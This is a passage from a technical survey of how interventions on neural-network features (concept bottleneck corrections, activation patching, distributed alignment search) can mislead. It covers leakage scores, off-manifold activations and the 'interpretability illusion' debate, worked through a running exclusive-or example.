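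The first pair is harder to interpret because its models use different types of feature. As Almudévar and colleagues explain, no finite score corresponds to complete certainty, so some of the 0.301 may come from writing in a poorly chosen value. The other two pairs avoid this problem because the models in each pair use the same type of feature.

### Measuring the leak directly

Parisini and colleagues also propose two scores that require no intervention. Both scores compare the information in the learned features with the information in the true concepts. They use mutual information, I, and entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a quantity. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

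The *concepts-task leakage score* measures how much more a feature reveals about the answer than its true concept does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

The *interconcept leakage score* does the same for the information that two features share:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) H(cⱼ)))

The score for a whole model is the average over its features or pairs of features.

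Both scores are easy to calculate for the exclusive-or task. Neither bit on its own carries information about y or the other bit, so the terms after the minus signs are zero. In the original network, neither feature on its own carries information about y or the other feature, so both scores are 0. In the leaky network, f1 contains an estimate of y that is right 95% of the time, which provides 0.71 of the 1 bit in y. CTL is therefore 0.71 for f1 and 0 for f2, with an average of 0.36. Estimates of c1 and y together also give an estimate of c2, so f1 now shares 0.14 bits with f2. Since f1 has an entropy of 2 bits and f2 has 1, ICL is 0.14/√2, or about 0.10.

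To test whether these scores predict the response to corrections, Parisini and colleagues trained models with different values of λ on eight datasets, some of them variants of each other. The correlation between CTL and S_int ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant on all eight. For ICL, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five. They also tested an older measure, the oracle impurity score, which is calculated by training extra networks to predict each concept from the features for the others, then comparing the results with predictions from the true concepts. It did worse, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.82.

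There is good evidence that leakage and poor responses occur together, but the correlations don't show that leakage causes the poor responses. Lowering λ increases leakage, but it also means training puts less weight on matching features to their concepts in other ways. The weakest correlation, on photographs of skin lesions, leaves about three quarters of the variation in S_int unexplained.

### When a bad response is not leakage

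Parisini and colleagues argue that a bottleneck model that responds poorly to corrections always has leakage, but one that responds well may have it too. In their terms, a poor response detects leakage with "perfect specificity" but "poor sensitivity".

The first half of this claim is too strong. An exclusive-or network that stores c1 in reverse also responds badly to the true value of c1, yet its f1 contains no information about y, and both leakage scores are 0. Measuring concept accuracy would quickly reveal this problem, since f1 would match c1 on only 20% of inputs.

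The robot model that Skirzyński and colleagues forced to ignore knees is a more realistic exception. A head trained on the true concepts would have used the knees, so this model would get a positive S_int without any hidden information. A poor response is a good reason to look for leakage, but the researcher still has to rule out other causes.

### When a good response hides leakage

The second half of the claim matters more for testing labels. When performance rises, the researcher is likely to accept the label, but may be wrong to do so if leakage survives the correction. A fall in performance gives the researcher a reason to doubt the label.

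Suppose the leaky exclusive-or network has also trained on corrected inputs. Its later layers have learned to compute f1 XOR f2 when f1 is exactly 0 or 1, but on ordinary inputs they still use the hidden estimate of y. In this version that estimate is right on 74% of inputs, so accuracy starts at 0.74. It rises to 0.90 when the researcher corrects f1 and to 1.00 when f2 is corrected as well. Replacing f1 with the wrong value of c1 instead lowers accuracy to 0.10. A correct label would give the same results, but on ordinary inputs this network never uses f1 as c1.

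Comparing accuracy on inputs where f1 is right with accuracy on inputs where it is wrong can expose the problem before any edit. In the original network, accuracy is 0.90 when f1 is right and 0.10 when it is wrong, but in this network it is 0.74 in both groups. Correcting f2 alone would also expose the problem, because accuracy would stay at 0.74 instead of rising to 0.80.

Something similar can happen in practice in concept embedding models, which have a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept. The encoder computes both vectors anew for each image, so both can carry a lot of extra information. A correction only selects one of the two vectors and leaves the extra information in it unchanged, whereas correcting a single number overwrites everything the number held.

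Parisini and colleagues found that these models had higher task accuracy when their vectors contained more information about the answer, and that task accuracy did not depend on concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier result that removing up to 90% of the concepts from the bird task left accuracy essentially unchanged. Some of the models with severe leakage still had an S_int of zero.

Training with simulated corrections can make the problem harder to detect. Parisini and colleagues show that the model may then put more information about the answer in the vector that the true value selects than in the other vector. They call this *alignment leakage*. They found it on the bird data and the artificial table but not on their other three datasets.

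With alignment leakage, writing in the true value can improve the answer just by selecting the more informative vector. The false-value control would not reveal this, because writing in the false value would make the answer worse even if the label were correct. A better control is to insert the "present" vector from a different image that also has the concept. If only the concept matters, this should help about as much as the image's own vector.

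### Can a steady rise rule leakage out?

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* offers a more optimistic reading of a good response. It adds a penalty to training, so that the model maximises

I(z; c) + I(c; y) − β I(x; c)

where x is the image, z is the encoder's internal representation, c stands for the learned concepts and β sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to keep information that helps with the answer and discard other details of the image. The researchers took the steady rise in the resulting models' intervention curves as a sign of minimal leakage, and attributed the dips in the curves of ordinary jointly trained models to leakage.

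The dips are plausible evidence of leakage, but the steady rise is weaker evidence of its absence, since concept embedding models can respond well to interventions while leaking heavily. The paper also measures leakage separately. On the bird data, the penalty lowered a jointly trained model's oracle impurity score from 4.69 to about 2.0. However, an independently trained model with yes-or-no concepts scored 3.77, even though its encoder never learned from the answers and its features had no intermediate values that could carry extra information. Since this model scored higher than the penalized one, the score must reflect something besides leakage.

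The penalty is also imprecise, because a concept is itself information about the image. In some comparisons, the models without the penalty retained less information about the image than the models with it. Almudévar and colleagues propose a more targeted penalty, on the information that a feature carries about the image once its true concept is known. Their penalty pulls each yes-or-no feature towards a fixed value, 3 for present and −3 for absent. This leaves less room for hidden information and determines which value to use when correcting a feature.

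### Accuracy that the concepts can't explain

Another way to detect leakage is to ask whether a model does better than its concepts should allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, adapt an earlier definition of leakage as surplus accuracy:

Λ = max(A_model − A_best, 0)

A_model is the model's accuracy with its own predicted concepts, and A_best is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the true ones.

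The researchers tested this on pictures of clothing with a deliberately incomplete list of eight concepts. One concept, "tops", doesn't distinguish between T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The true concept values allowed a classification accuracy of only 60.0%, but an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, a surplus of 31.2 percentage points. It predicted the concepts themselves with 96.7% accuracy. As the researchers replaced its predicted concept values with the true ones, its classification accuracy fell towards 60%, because the corrections removed the information that had produced the surplus.

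Kalampalikis and colleagues removed the extra information by allowing each type of clothing to depend only on the concepts relevant to it. Variation in the "shoes" feature could then no longer help tell a shirt from a pullover. Accuracy fell to about 57% because the relevant concepts don't contain enough information to identify the type of clothing.

A surplus is strong evidence of leakage because it has to come from information outside the true concepts. But when the true concepts completely determine the answer, a model can't have a surplus, however much it leaks. The leaky exclusive-or network has an accuracy of 0.95, and the true bits allow 1.00, so Λ is zero. Λ is also zero for every model in the matched pairs, including the one with an S_int of 0.674.

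Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, avoid this limit by testing incomplete subsets of the concepts. They start with the concept least correlated with the answer and add the others one at a time. At each step they train one simple classifier on the model's concept values and another on the true values, then average the first classifier's advantage over all the steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary concept bottleneck models scored 0.18 on artificial 3D scenes, 0.41 on celebrity faces and 0.10 on birds. The model for the artificial scenes leaked even though it predicted its concepts with an average AUROC of 0.99.

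### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is often necessary, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a model that relies strictly on an incomplete list will be inaccurate. The sensible goal is then to control the extra information so that it doesn't interfere with corrections.

The paper calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. Divide each feature ĉᵢ into c̄ᵢ, the part that a correction overwrites, and uᵢ, the part that it leaves alone, and let u stand for all of the latter together. The conditions are:

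- sufficiency: I(y; u | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)
- localisation: I(y; c̄ᵢ | uᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

The bar means "given", and the subscript −i means all the features or concepts except i. Sufficiency requires the untouched parts to contain all the information in the image that helps with the answer and is missing from the true concepts. Localisation requires the part that a correction overwrites to contribute as much to the answer as the true concept does, so that the network has not stored the concept's contribution elsewhere.

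To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the model's task loss with every concept corrected to the training objective. With a flexible enough head, the lowest possible value of this loss is the remaining uncertainty about the answer:

H(y | c, u) = H(y | c) − I(y; u | c)

Training can't change H(y | c), which depends only on the data, so it can lower the loss further only by increasing I(y; u | c), the information needed for sufficiency. The loss doesn't guarantee localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training tends to produce it, because using a concept from the place where the correction supplies it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

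The main experiment used the bird task with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 extra unlabeled activations that corrections did not change. Trained with the added loss, this leaky model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model with independent training and no extra activations. The two models predicted concepts almost equally well, and the leaky model did better over the whole range of corrections. Without the added loss, large leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

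Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model's head used for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the added loss, the overlap was only 2.0. This suggests that the leaky model used the labelled concepts much as the non-leaky one did, although much of its extra accuracy must have come from activations that no label describes.

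This is a good argument against treating all leakage as a reason to reject a label. Editing one direction in a language model leaves plenty of information in the rest of the activations that the label doesn't mention. Extra information threatens the test when it is inside the edited feature, or when it is elsewhere but changes how the network responds to the edit. The two conditions don't remove this danger entirely. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, that a correction can still do harm when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds.

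The added loss also complicates the test. Espinosa Zarlenga applied it to an ordinary network with no concept loss, overwriting 22 chosen neurons near the output with the true concepts during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81. That is impressive for neurons trained without a concept loss, but well below the ordinary bottleneck model's 0.94. A researcher who saw only the improvement after corrections could easily overestimate how well those neurons represent the concepts without corrections.

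## What if the edited activation is one the network never produces?

An edit can create an *off-manifold activation*, meaning one unlike any the network produces on real inputs, even when it sets a feature to its true value. The later layers learn only from activations that the earlier layers produce, so training doesn't directly determine how they respond to an off-manifold one. The output may therefore be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

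The simplest cause is an edit that is too large. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Editing along a probe's direction can cause the same problem if that direction includes parts that hardly vary on real inputs. Emneby and colleagues found a direction with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸, so any noticeable movement along it is far outside the usual range. Such movement had almost no effect on their network's output, but another network might react strongly.

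A value of ordinary size can also conflict with other features that still encode the error. Grant and colleagues show this geometrically. Suppose the real activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and an edit combines the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another. Combining (r, 0) and (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. They prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

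Such a conflict can make a correct label look worse than it is. Suppose the exclusive-or network keeps a second copy of f1, g1, which always equals f1 on real inputs, and the later layers treat c1 as 1 only if both copies are 1. Accuracy is still 0.74. A researcher then writes the true c1 into f1 alone. Where f1 was wrongly 1, it becomes 0 and the later layers use the correct value of c1. Where f1 was wrongly 0, g1 is still 0 and the error remains. If the two kinds of error are equally common, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, an increase only half as large as expected.

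### A route that real inputs never use

False gains are harder to notice. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit can steer the output through a direction that the network does not normally use in its computation.

An activation made of two numbers, (p, q), is enough to show how. The first number, p, depends on the labelled property, but the later layers don't use it. Makelov and colleagues call this a *disconnected* direction. The second, q, is a *dormant* direction: it can affect the output, which contains a term kq, but it is 0 on every real input. Every real activation therefore has the form (p, 0).

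Now suppose a researcher has labelled the mixed direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2), and wants to give it the value it has on another input, whose activation is (p′, 0). The value along v has to change from p/√2 to p′/√2, so the edited activation is

h̃ = (p, 0) + ((p′ − p)/√2) · (1/√2, 1/√2) = ((p + p′)/2, (p′ − p)/2)

The output changes by k(p′ − p)/2. Editing p alone would not change the output because the later layers don't use p, and copying q alone would not change it because q is 0 on both inputs. The mixed direction carries information through p and affects the output through q. An oracle intervention that set v to its average value on inputs with the property would have the same effect.

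The researchers also built a small network in which this edit gives the same output as a correct one. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃. Without an edit, h₂ is 0, so the output is x and comes entirely from h₃. Suppose x is 1, and a researcher replaces the value along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) with its value for an input of 5. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output expected if the label were correct, even though h₃ still holds its old value of 1.

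### The experiment in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone milk, and the text stops just before naming the recipient. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name.

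The MLP of layer 8 is between these two groups. It processes each token separately and had seemed to contribute little. It computes 3,072 hidden activations and then reduces them to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected, meaning they can't affect anything later.

The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that exchanging its value between inputs produces the desired outputs. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the model's running total after layer 8. They then exchanged values between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, using names and templates absent from training. The table shows how far the correct name's log-odds lead over the repeated name fell. A fall of 100% means the lead disappeared on average.

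| What the researchers exchanged | Fall in the lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and swapping the entire layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual stream direction passed both tests, though its "disconnected" part was defined only approximately, as the part that three important later heads can't read.

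A further test gives stronger evidence that the MLP direction doesn't reflect anything the layer had learned. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction, and its effect was even larger. They expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging information, so they advise searching in the running total instead, because everything written at a token position has to pass through it.

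### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the results as ordinary facts about representations spread over many neurons.

They argue first that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail. In the three-number network, both sides agree that h₃ carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), but the output ignores part of this, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Subtracting that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying a value of 5 into an input of 1 along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8. The good direction loses 80% of its effect and would count as an illusion.

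This figure depends on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues suggest that scaling the remainder back to length 1 would make the loss larger, but a direct calculation gives an output of 5, with no loss. The suspect direction also shows no loss with the scaling, and without it keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network because there is only one output, and any direction that affects it leaves a remainder pointing the same way. This supports Wu and colleagues' wider point. The test is more informative in the GPT-2 layer, which has 768 outputs.

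Wu and colleagues also think that the GPT-2 experiment failed to find anything in the MLP, since the exchange switched only 4.2% of answers. They point out that if a model gave the correct name a probability of 0.505, lowering it to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50%. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2's lead was much larger, averaging about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in that lead would reduce the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. The result of an oracle intervention likewise depends on how a researcher scores it, since this direction would produce a large gain in probability but hardly any in accuracy.

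Their objection to a second experiment, on factual knowledge, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If a direction is trained and tested on the same pair, training may only have found a way to make the model give the other answer.

The two groups agree on a good deal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, editing the running total switched about 70% of answers and editing the MLP switched 4%. They also concluded that the MLP carries almost no information about the order of the names, and they too expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common. The two groups still disagree about whether a route that is inactive on real inputs should count as part of the network's mechanism.

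The exclusive-or network shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose its later layers compute g1 XOR f2, and one further unit reverses the answer whenever f1 and g1 differ. They never differ on real inputs, so the unit is always inactive. Writing the true c1 into f1 activates the unit exactly where f1 was wrong, and accuracy rises to 0.90. Writing in the false value gives 0.10. We could say that the network doesn't use f1 and the edit activated a path that real inputs never activate. We could equally say that the later layers compute f1 XOR f2, because g1 XOR (f1 XOR g1) always equals f1.

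Makelov and colleagues accept that their small network can be redescribed in a similar way. They argue that doing this in GPT-2 would mean mixing the activations of separate components. The MLP could also contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely, partly because the effect persists with random weights.

One way to decide is to disable the inactive unit. The exclusive-or network's accuracy on real inputs would stay at 0.74, but correcting f1 would no longer help. If the label is meant to describe what the network does on real inputs, this result counts against it, and Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument. The result matters less to someone who only wants a reliable way to correct the network.

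### How far edited activations diverge

Grant and colleagues measured how common off-manifold activations are by testing three methods on Llama-based language models: adding the difference between two average activations, rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search. For each method, they calculated the earth mover's distance between edited and real activations, which is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of real activations.

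They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, adding a change d with Wd = 0 doesn't affect the layer's output, because W(h + d) = Wh. A change may also be harmless if the later layers respond only to a value's sign and the sign stays the same. But whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still disturb an intermediate step the researcher wants to explain.

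The paper's example of a harmful divergence is a small network with three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The network's output is "A" if the units' total is above zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two kinds of real activation. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the two class averages.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
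| Real A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Real A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Real B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, first kind | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, second kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention appears to succeed completely because both edits change the answer to A, but the first edit works only through unit 3, which is never active on real inputs. When Grant and colleagues moved this edited activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations, the answer went back to B.

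An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network with the edited activation gives the intended answer when a context value is below 0.75 and an unrelated third answer when it is higher. Without the edit, the network gives the third answer only when the context value is above 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the side effect.

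Grant and colleagues propose training the edit to stay close to real activations. For each edited activation, they average the real ones with the same combination of true values and penalise the edit for being far from that average. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the edits less successful. In a simulated task, training on this penalty alone lowered the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept the success rate above 99%. Edits with smaller distances also tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on.

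The penalty makes hidden routes less likely but can't rule them out, as the researchers acknowledge. It also relies on the assumption that the average of good activations is itself a good activation, which is false in their three-unit example. The average of the two real A activations gives a total of 0, so the network classifies it as B. For the same reason, an oracle intervention that writes in the average activation for the true value may fail even though the label is right.

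### Outputs that match neither input

An off-manifold activation may also lead to an answer that nobody intended. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which a claim followed a short rationale. One of eight hidden states determined the correct claim. They copied the rationale's activations after the first layer from one sequence into a run on another, and checked which claim the model produced.

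In three of the four versions of the model, every output matched one of the two sequences. In the fourth, 73.4% matched the sequence the inserted activations came from, 25.0% matched the sequence they were inserted into, and 1.6% matched neither. The researchers suggest that the edit pushed the model into a third state. This is only one case out of 64, but the model made no errors on ordinary test sequences, so general inaccuracy probably doesn't explain it.

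A score that compares only the old answer with the intended one would miss cases where the model gives neither. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) therefore separately counts outputs that are neither clearly correct nor hallucinated. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) compares each edited run with one specific prediction. If the inserted activation represents an entity e and the model is about to apply a relation r, the result should be r(e). The exclusive-or task can't reveal a third state because it has only two possible answers.

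### Practical checks

A researcher can measure how far each edited activation is from the nearest real ones and compare this with the usual distance between real activations. The overall distance can mislead in a layer with thousands of activations, because a small movement along a dormant direction may matter more than a large one that doesn't affect later layers. It helps to measure the change along directions that later layers are known to use. Makelov and colleagues did this in GPT-2 and found that the MLP's contribution along such a direction barely depended on the order of the names before the edit, but strongly depended on it afterwards.

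Grant and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a divergence matters. They fit a flat surface to the real activations near the edited one, take the part of the edited activation that lies off that surface, and add it to many other real activations. If the outputs hardly change, the divergence is probably harmless. The test can still miss effects that depend on a context outside the test set.

Repeating the edit at a range of strengths can show whether the gain depends on extreme values. A score that rises and then falls, as it did when Tucker and colleagues pushed activations closer to the true parse, suggests that the stronger edits do damage. In the three-unit example, unit 1 responds to even a weak edit, while unit 3 stays inactive until the edit reaches two thirds of its full strength. A sudden jump is therefore a reason to look for a hidden route, although ordinary mechanisms can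 have thresholds too. The two-number example would pass this check because its output changes in proportion to the edit's strength from the start.

An experiment can also hold strength constant and vary the direction. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) replaces each successful inserted activation with increasingly dissimilar ones of the same length, ending with a random direction. This shows whether the activation's content matters or only its length. But an activation of normal length can still be one the network never produces.

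Performance on unrelated text is a useful test for general damage, so the steady perplexity in the 2018 LSTM experiment is reassuring. But an average over thousands of words can hide a serious effect on a few of them. Unrelated text may also have no true value for the labelled quantity, so the researcher has to choose a value to insert. Predictions for other words in the test sentences are often more informative.

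Taking the value from a real input known to have the property avoids extreme values and gives the later layers input in a form the network normally produces. But the network may still never produce that value in combination with the others present. Makelov and colleagues took all their values from real sentences, and so did Ananthula and Kumarappan in their swaps. Even a complete state copied from a correct run may not help if it doesn't fit the run that receives it.

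*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines what this check leaves out. When one part of a network feeds another, researchers who replace only one part at a time see few of the possible combinations, so they may miss an interaction between the two. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 and two Qwen models, the mean square of the interaction the researchers expected was over ten times larger when they replaced both parts than when they replaced only one.

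They therefore recommend testing whether an effect stays the same after a change elsewhere. In the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between names, changing an earlier head altered the effect of a later one by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The result held up on 24 new prompts, although Kadu and colleagues call it exploratory. In other tasks the effect ought to change. If both labels in the exclusive-or network are right, correcting f1 should raise accuracy by 0.16 when f2 is left alone and by 0.20 when f2 is already corrected.

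## Why might the truth fail to help, or do harm?

A correction can fail to help even when the meaning of the corrected value is clear. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions photographs in three stages. A detector lists words for what the picture shows, a language model without access to the picture turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a third component picks the best one. The researchers paid people to correct the detector's list, then ran the other two stages. On 1,000 photographs, correcting the nouns raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, but correcting the verbs lowered it to 57.1%.

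That fall is only seven captions and may be chance, but correcting the verbs clearly brought no gain like the one from correcting the nouns. This is a poor reason to doubt that the verbs stand for activities, because Nushi and colleagues give two better explanations. The detector's verbs were already fairly accurate, with a precision of 0.80 compared with 0.44 for its nouns, so there was less to correct. The language model also sometimes built nonsensical captions around a corrected verb, such as "A woman holding an office".

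When the label itself is in doubt, a researcher has to rule out explanations like these before counting a missing gain against it.

### Ways to get no gain

Correcting f1 in the original exclusive-or network raises accuracy from 0.74 to 0.90. In the six altered networks in the table, the same edit either does not help or does harm.

| What is different about the network | No edit | True c1 in f1 | False c1 in f1 | Experiment that identifies the cause |
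|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers use no estimate of c1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Remove all information about c1: still 0.50 |
| Later layers use a second copy of f1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Correct both copies: 0.90 |
| The network has used f1 before the edit | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Edit an earlier layer: 0.90 |
| f1 is already right on every input | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Compare f1 with c1: no errors |
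| f2 is wrong only where f1 is also wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Count changed answers: 20% |
| f1 is 0 or 3, and later layers treat values below 2 as 0 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Write 3 instead of 1: 0.90 |

Setting the feature to a false value tests whether later layers respond to it. If accuracy falls to 0.10, they do, and the true value's failure to raise accuracy must have another cause. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar pattern in concept bottleneck models. The more a model's answers depended on its labelled concepts, the more it gained from correct values and lost from incorrect ones. A network that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both.

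If neither value has any effect, the researcher can remove the information instead of changing it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a method which Elazar and co-workers introduced in 2021. It repeatedly finds directions that predict a property and deletes them, then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. The repeated search also finds copies of the information that a linear probe can detect.

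*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict many task variables from the internal states of networks that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes and visual reasoning problems. But removing those variables did about as much damage as the random controls, and much less than changing the whole state. The networks depended on their states, but apparently not on the directions the probes had found.

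An unchanged score may also mean only that the researcher measured the wrong output. When the researchers disabled one of the network's two internal states at every step, accuracy on individual output symbols hardly changed, but the rate of valid paths fell by 32.5%. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that swapping an internal state changed which candidate answer a language model mentioned next but almost never changed its final answer, so scoring only final answers would have missed the effect.

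### Edits that come too late

A feature can hold the right information at a layer where it no longer affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in an image. These networks process the image in patches and form their answer at one extra position. In the final layers, probes could accurately read the count from the patches containing objects, but replacing the activations there had little effect on the answer. The paper suggests that the network no longer moved information from the patches to the answer position. In the middle layers, the object patches did affect the answer, although probes read the count from them less accurately.

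A researcher who chose the layer where the probe works best would therefore be choosing a bad place for an oracle intervention. Repeating the edit at several layers would reveal the problem, because the edit would help at earlier layers but not at later ones.

Timing may also explain why language models fail at two-step questions. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They selected cases where the model could name both John Lennon and his spouse when asked separately, but failed to combine the two facts. They hypothesized that the model sometimes identifies Lennon only in layers after those that could recall his spouse.

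*Hopping Too Late* proposes that models fail some two-hop questions because they identify the intermediate entity too late for the remaining layers to use it. It tests this with back-patching, which copies activations from later layers into earlier ones. In six models, back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures. But a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. The direct evidence on timing is also mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate entity first became readable in a later layer when the model failed than when it succeeded, but in the other two it became readable slightly earlier. *Layer-Order Inversion* instead attributes the failures to weak recall in the early layers, which remains a plausible explanation.

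### Errors that cancel

So far, the two features in the exclusive-or network have mostly made independent errors. If their errors coincide, a correct label may not improve accuracy and can even reduce it, because two wrong bits still give the right answer.

Suppose f1 is wrong on 20% of inputs and f2 on 10%, and f2 is wrong only where f1 is too. Both features are right on 80% of inputs and both are wrong on 10%. The output is correct in both cases, because two errors cancel, so baseline accuracy is 0.90. Correcting f1 fixes the output on the 10% of inputs where only f1 was wrong but spoils it on the 10% where both were, so accuracy stays at 0.90.

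Now suppose f1 is the better feature. It is wrong on 10% of inputs, all of them among the 20% where f2 is wrong. Baseline accuracy is again 0.90, but f1 is never wrong alone, so correcting it fixes no wrong outputs and lowers accuracy to 0.80.

| | Independent errors | f2's 10% within f1's 20% | f1's 10% within f2's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only f1 wrong (answer repaired) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both wrong (answer spoiled) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
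| Accuracy before | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy after | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gain | 0.16 | 0 | −0.10 |

In every column the gain from correcting f1 is

gain = P(only f1 wrong) − P(both wrong)

and both labels are right. The usual controls confirm this. Writing the false c1 into f1 lowers accuracy to 0.10 in the first altered network and 0.20 in the second. Correcting both features raises accuracy to 1.00 in both.

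If the ceiling is estimated from inputs where f1 is already right, coinciding errors do make the estimate too high. It is 1.00 in the first altered network, where the true ceiling is 0.90, and 0.89 in the second, where the true ceiling is 0.80.

Such errors are quite likely in a trained network, partly because training on the final answer doesn't penalise errors that cancel. Nushi and colleagues describe the same problem in systems with separate components. If engineers have tuned a later component to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes, correcting the mistakes leaves the compensation in place. In one of their examples, the detector mistakenly listed the word "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model treated a bear with glasses as unlikely and described a person instead.

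### How a correction relocates an error

Verghese and colleagues give this failure a general definition. Let S be the set of concepts that the researcher corrects, ĉ^(S) the concept values after those corrections, and z any other activations that the head r receives, which stay as they were. The expected loss is

R_S = E[ L(r(ĉ^(S), z), y) ]

and the *intervention harm* is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_∅ is the loss with no corrections. The correction is harmful if η is above zero. This is the gain with its sign reversed, measured in loss. Harm is *partial* if the researcher has corrected only some of the concepts, and *endpoint* harm if all of them.

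Their theorem shows how far sufficiency and localisation, the two proposed conditions for benign leakage, fall short of ruling harm out. For every ε > 0 and every M > 0, there is a task and a model for which

Δ_suff < ε, Δ_loc = 0, η > M

Δ_suff and Δ_loc measure how far the model is from meeting the sufficiency and localisation conditions exactly. A model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, and a true correction can still raise its loss by any amount.

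Their proof uses an exclusive-or. There is one labelled concept c and one unlabelled factor u, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is y = c + bu, where b is a number above 1. The model's estimate ĉ is wrong with probability p. It also has an extra activation z = ĉ XOR u. The head recovers u by combining the two, and computes

r(ĉ, z) = ĉ + b(ĉ XOR z)

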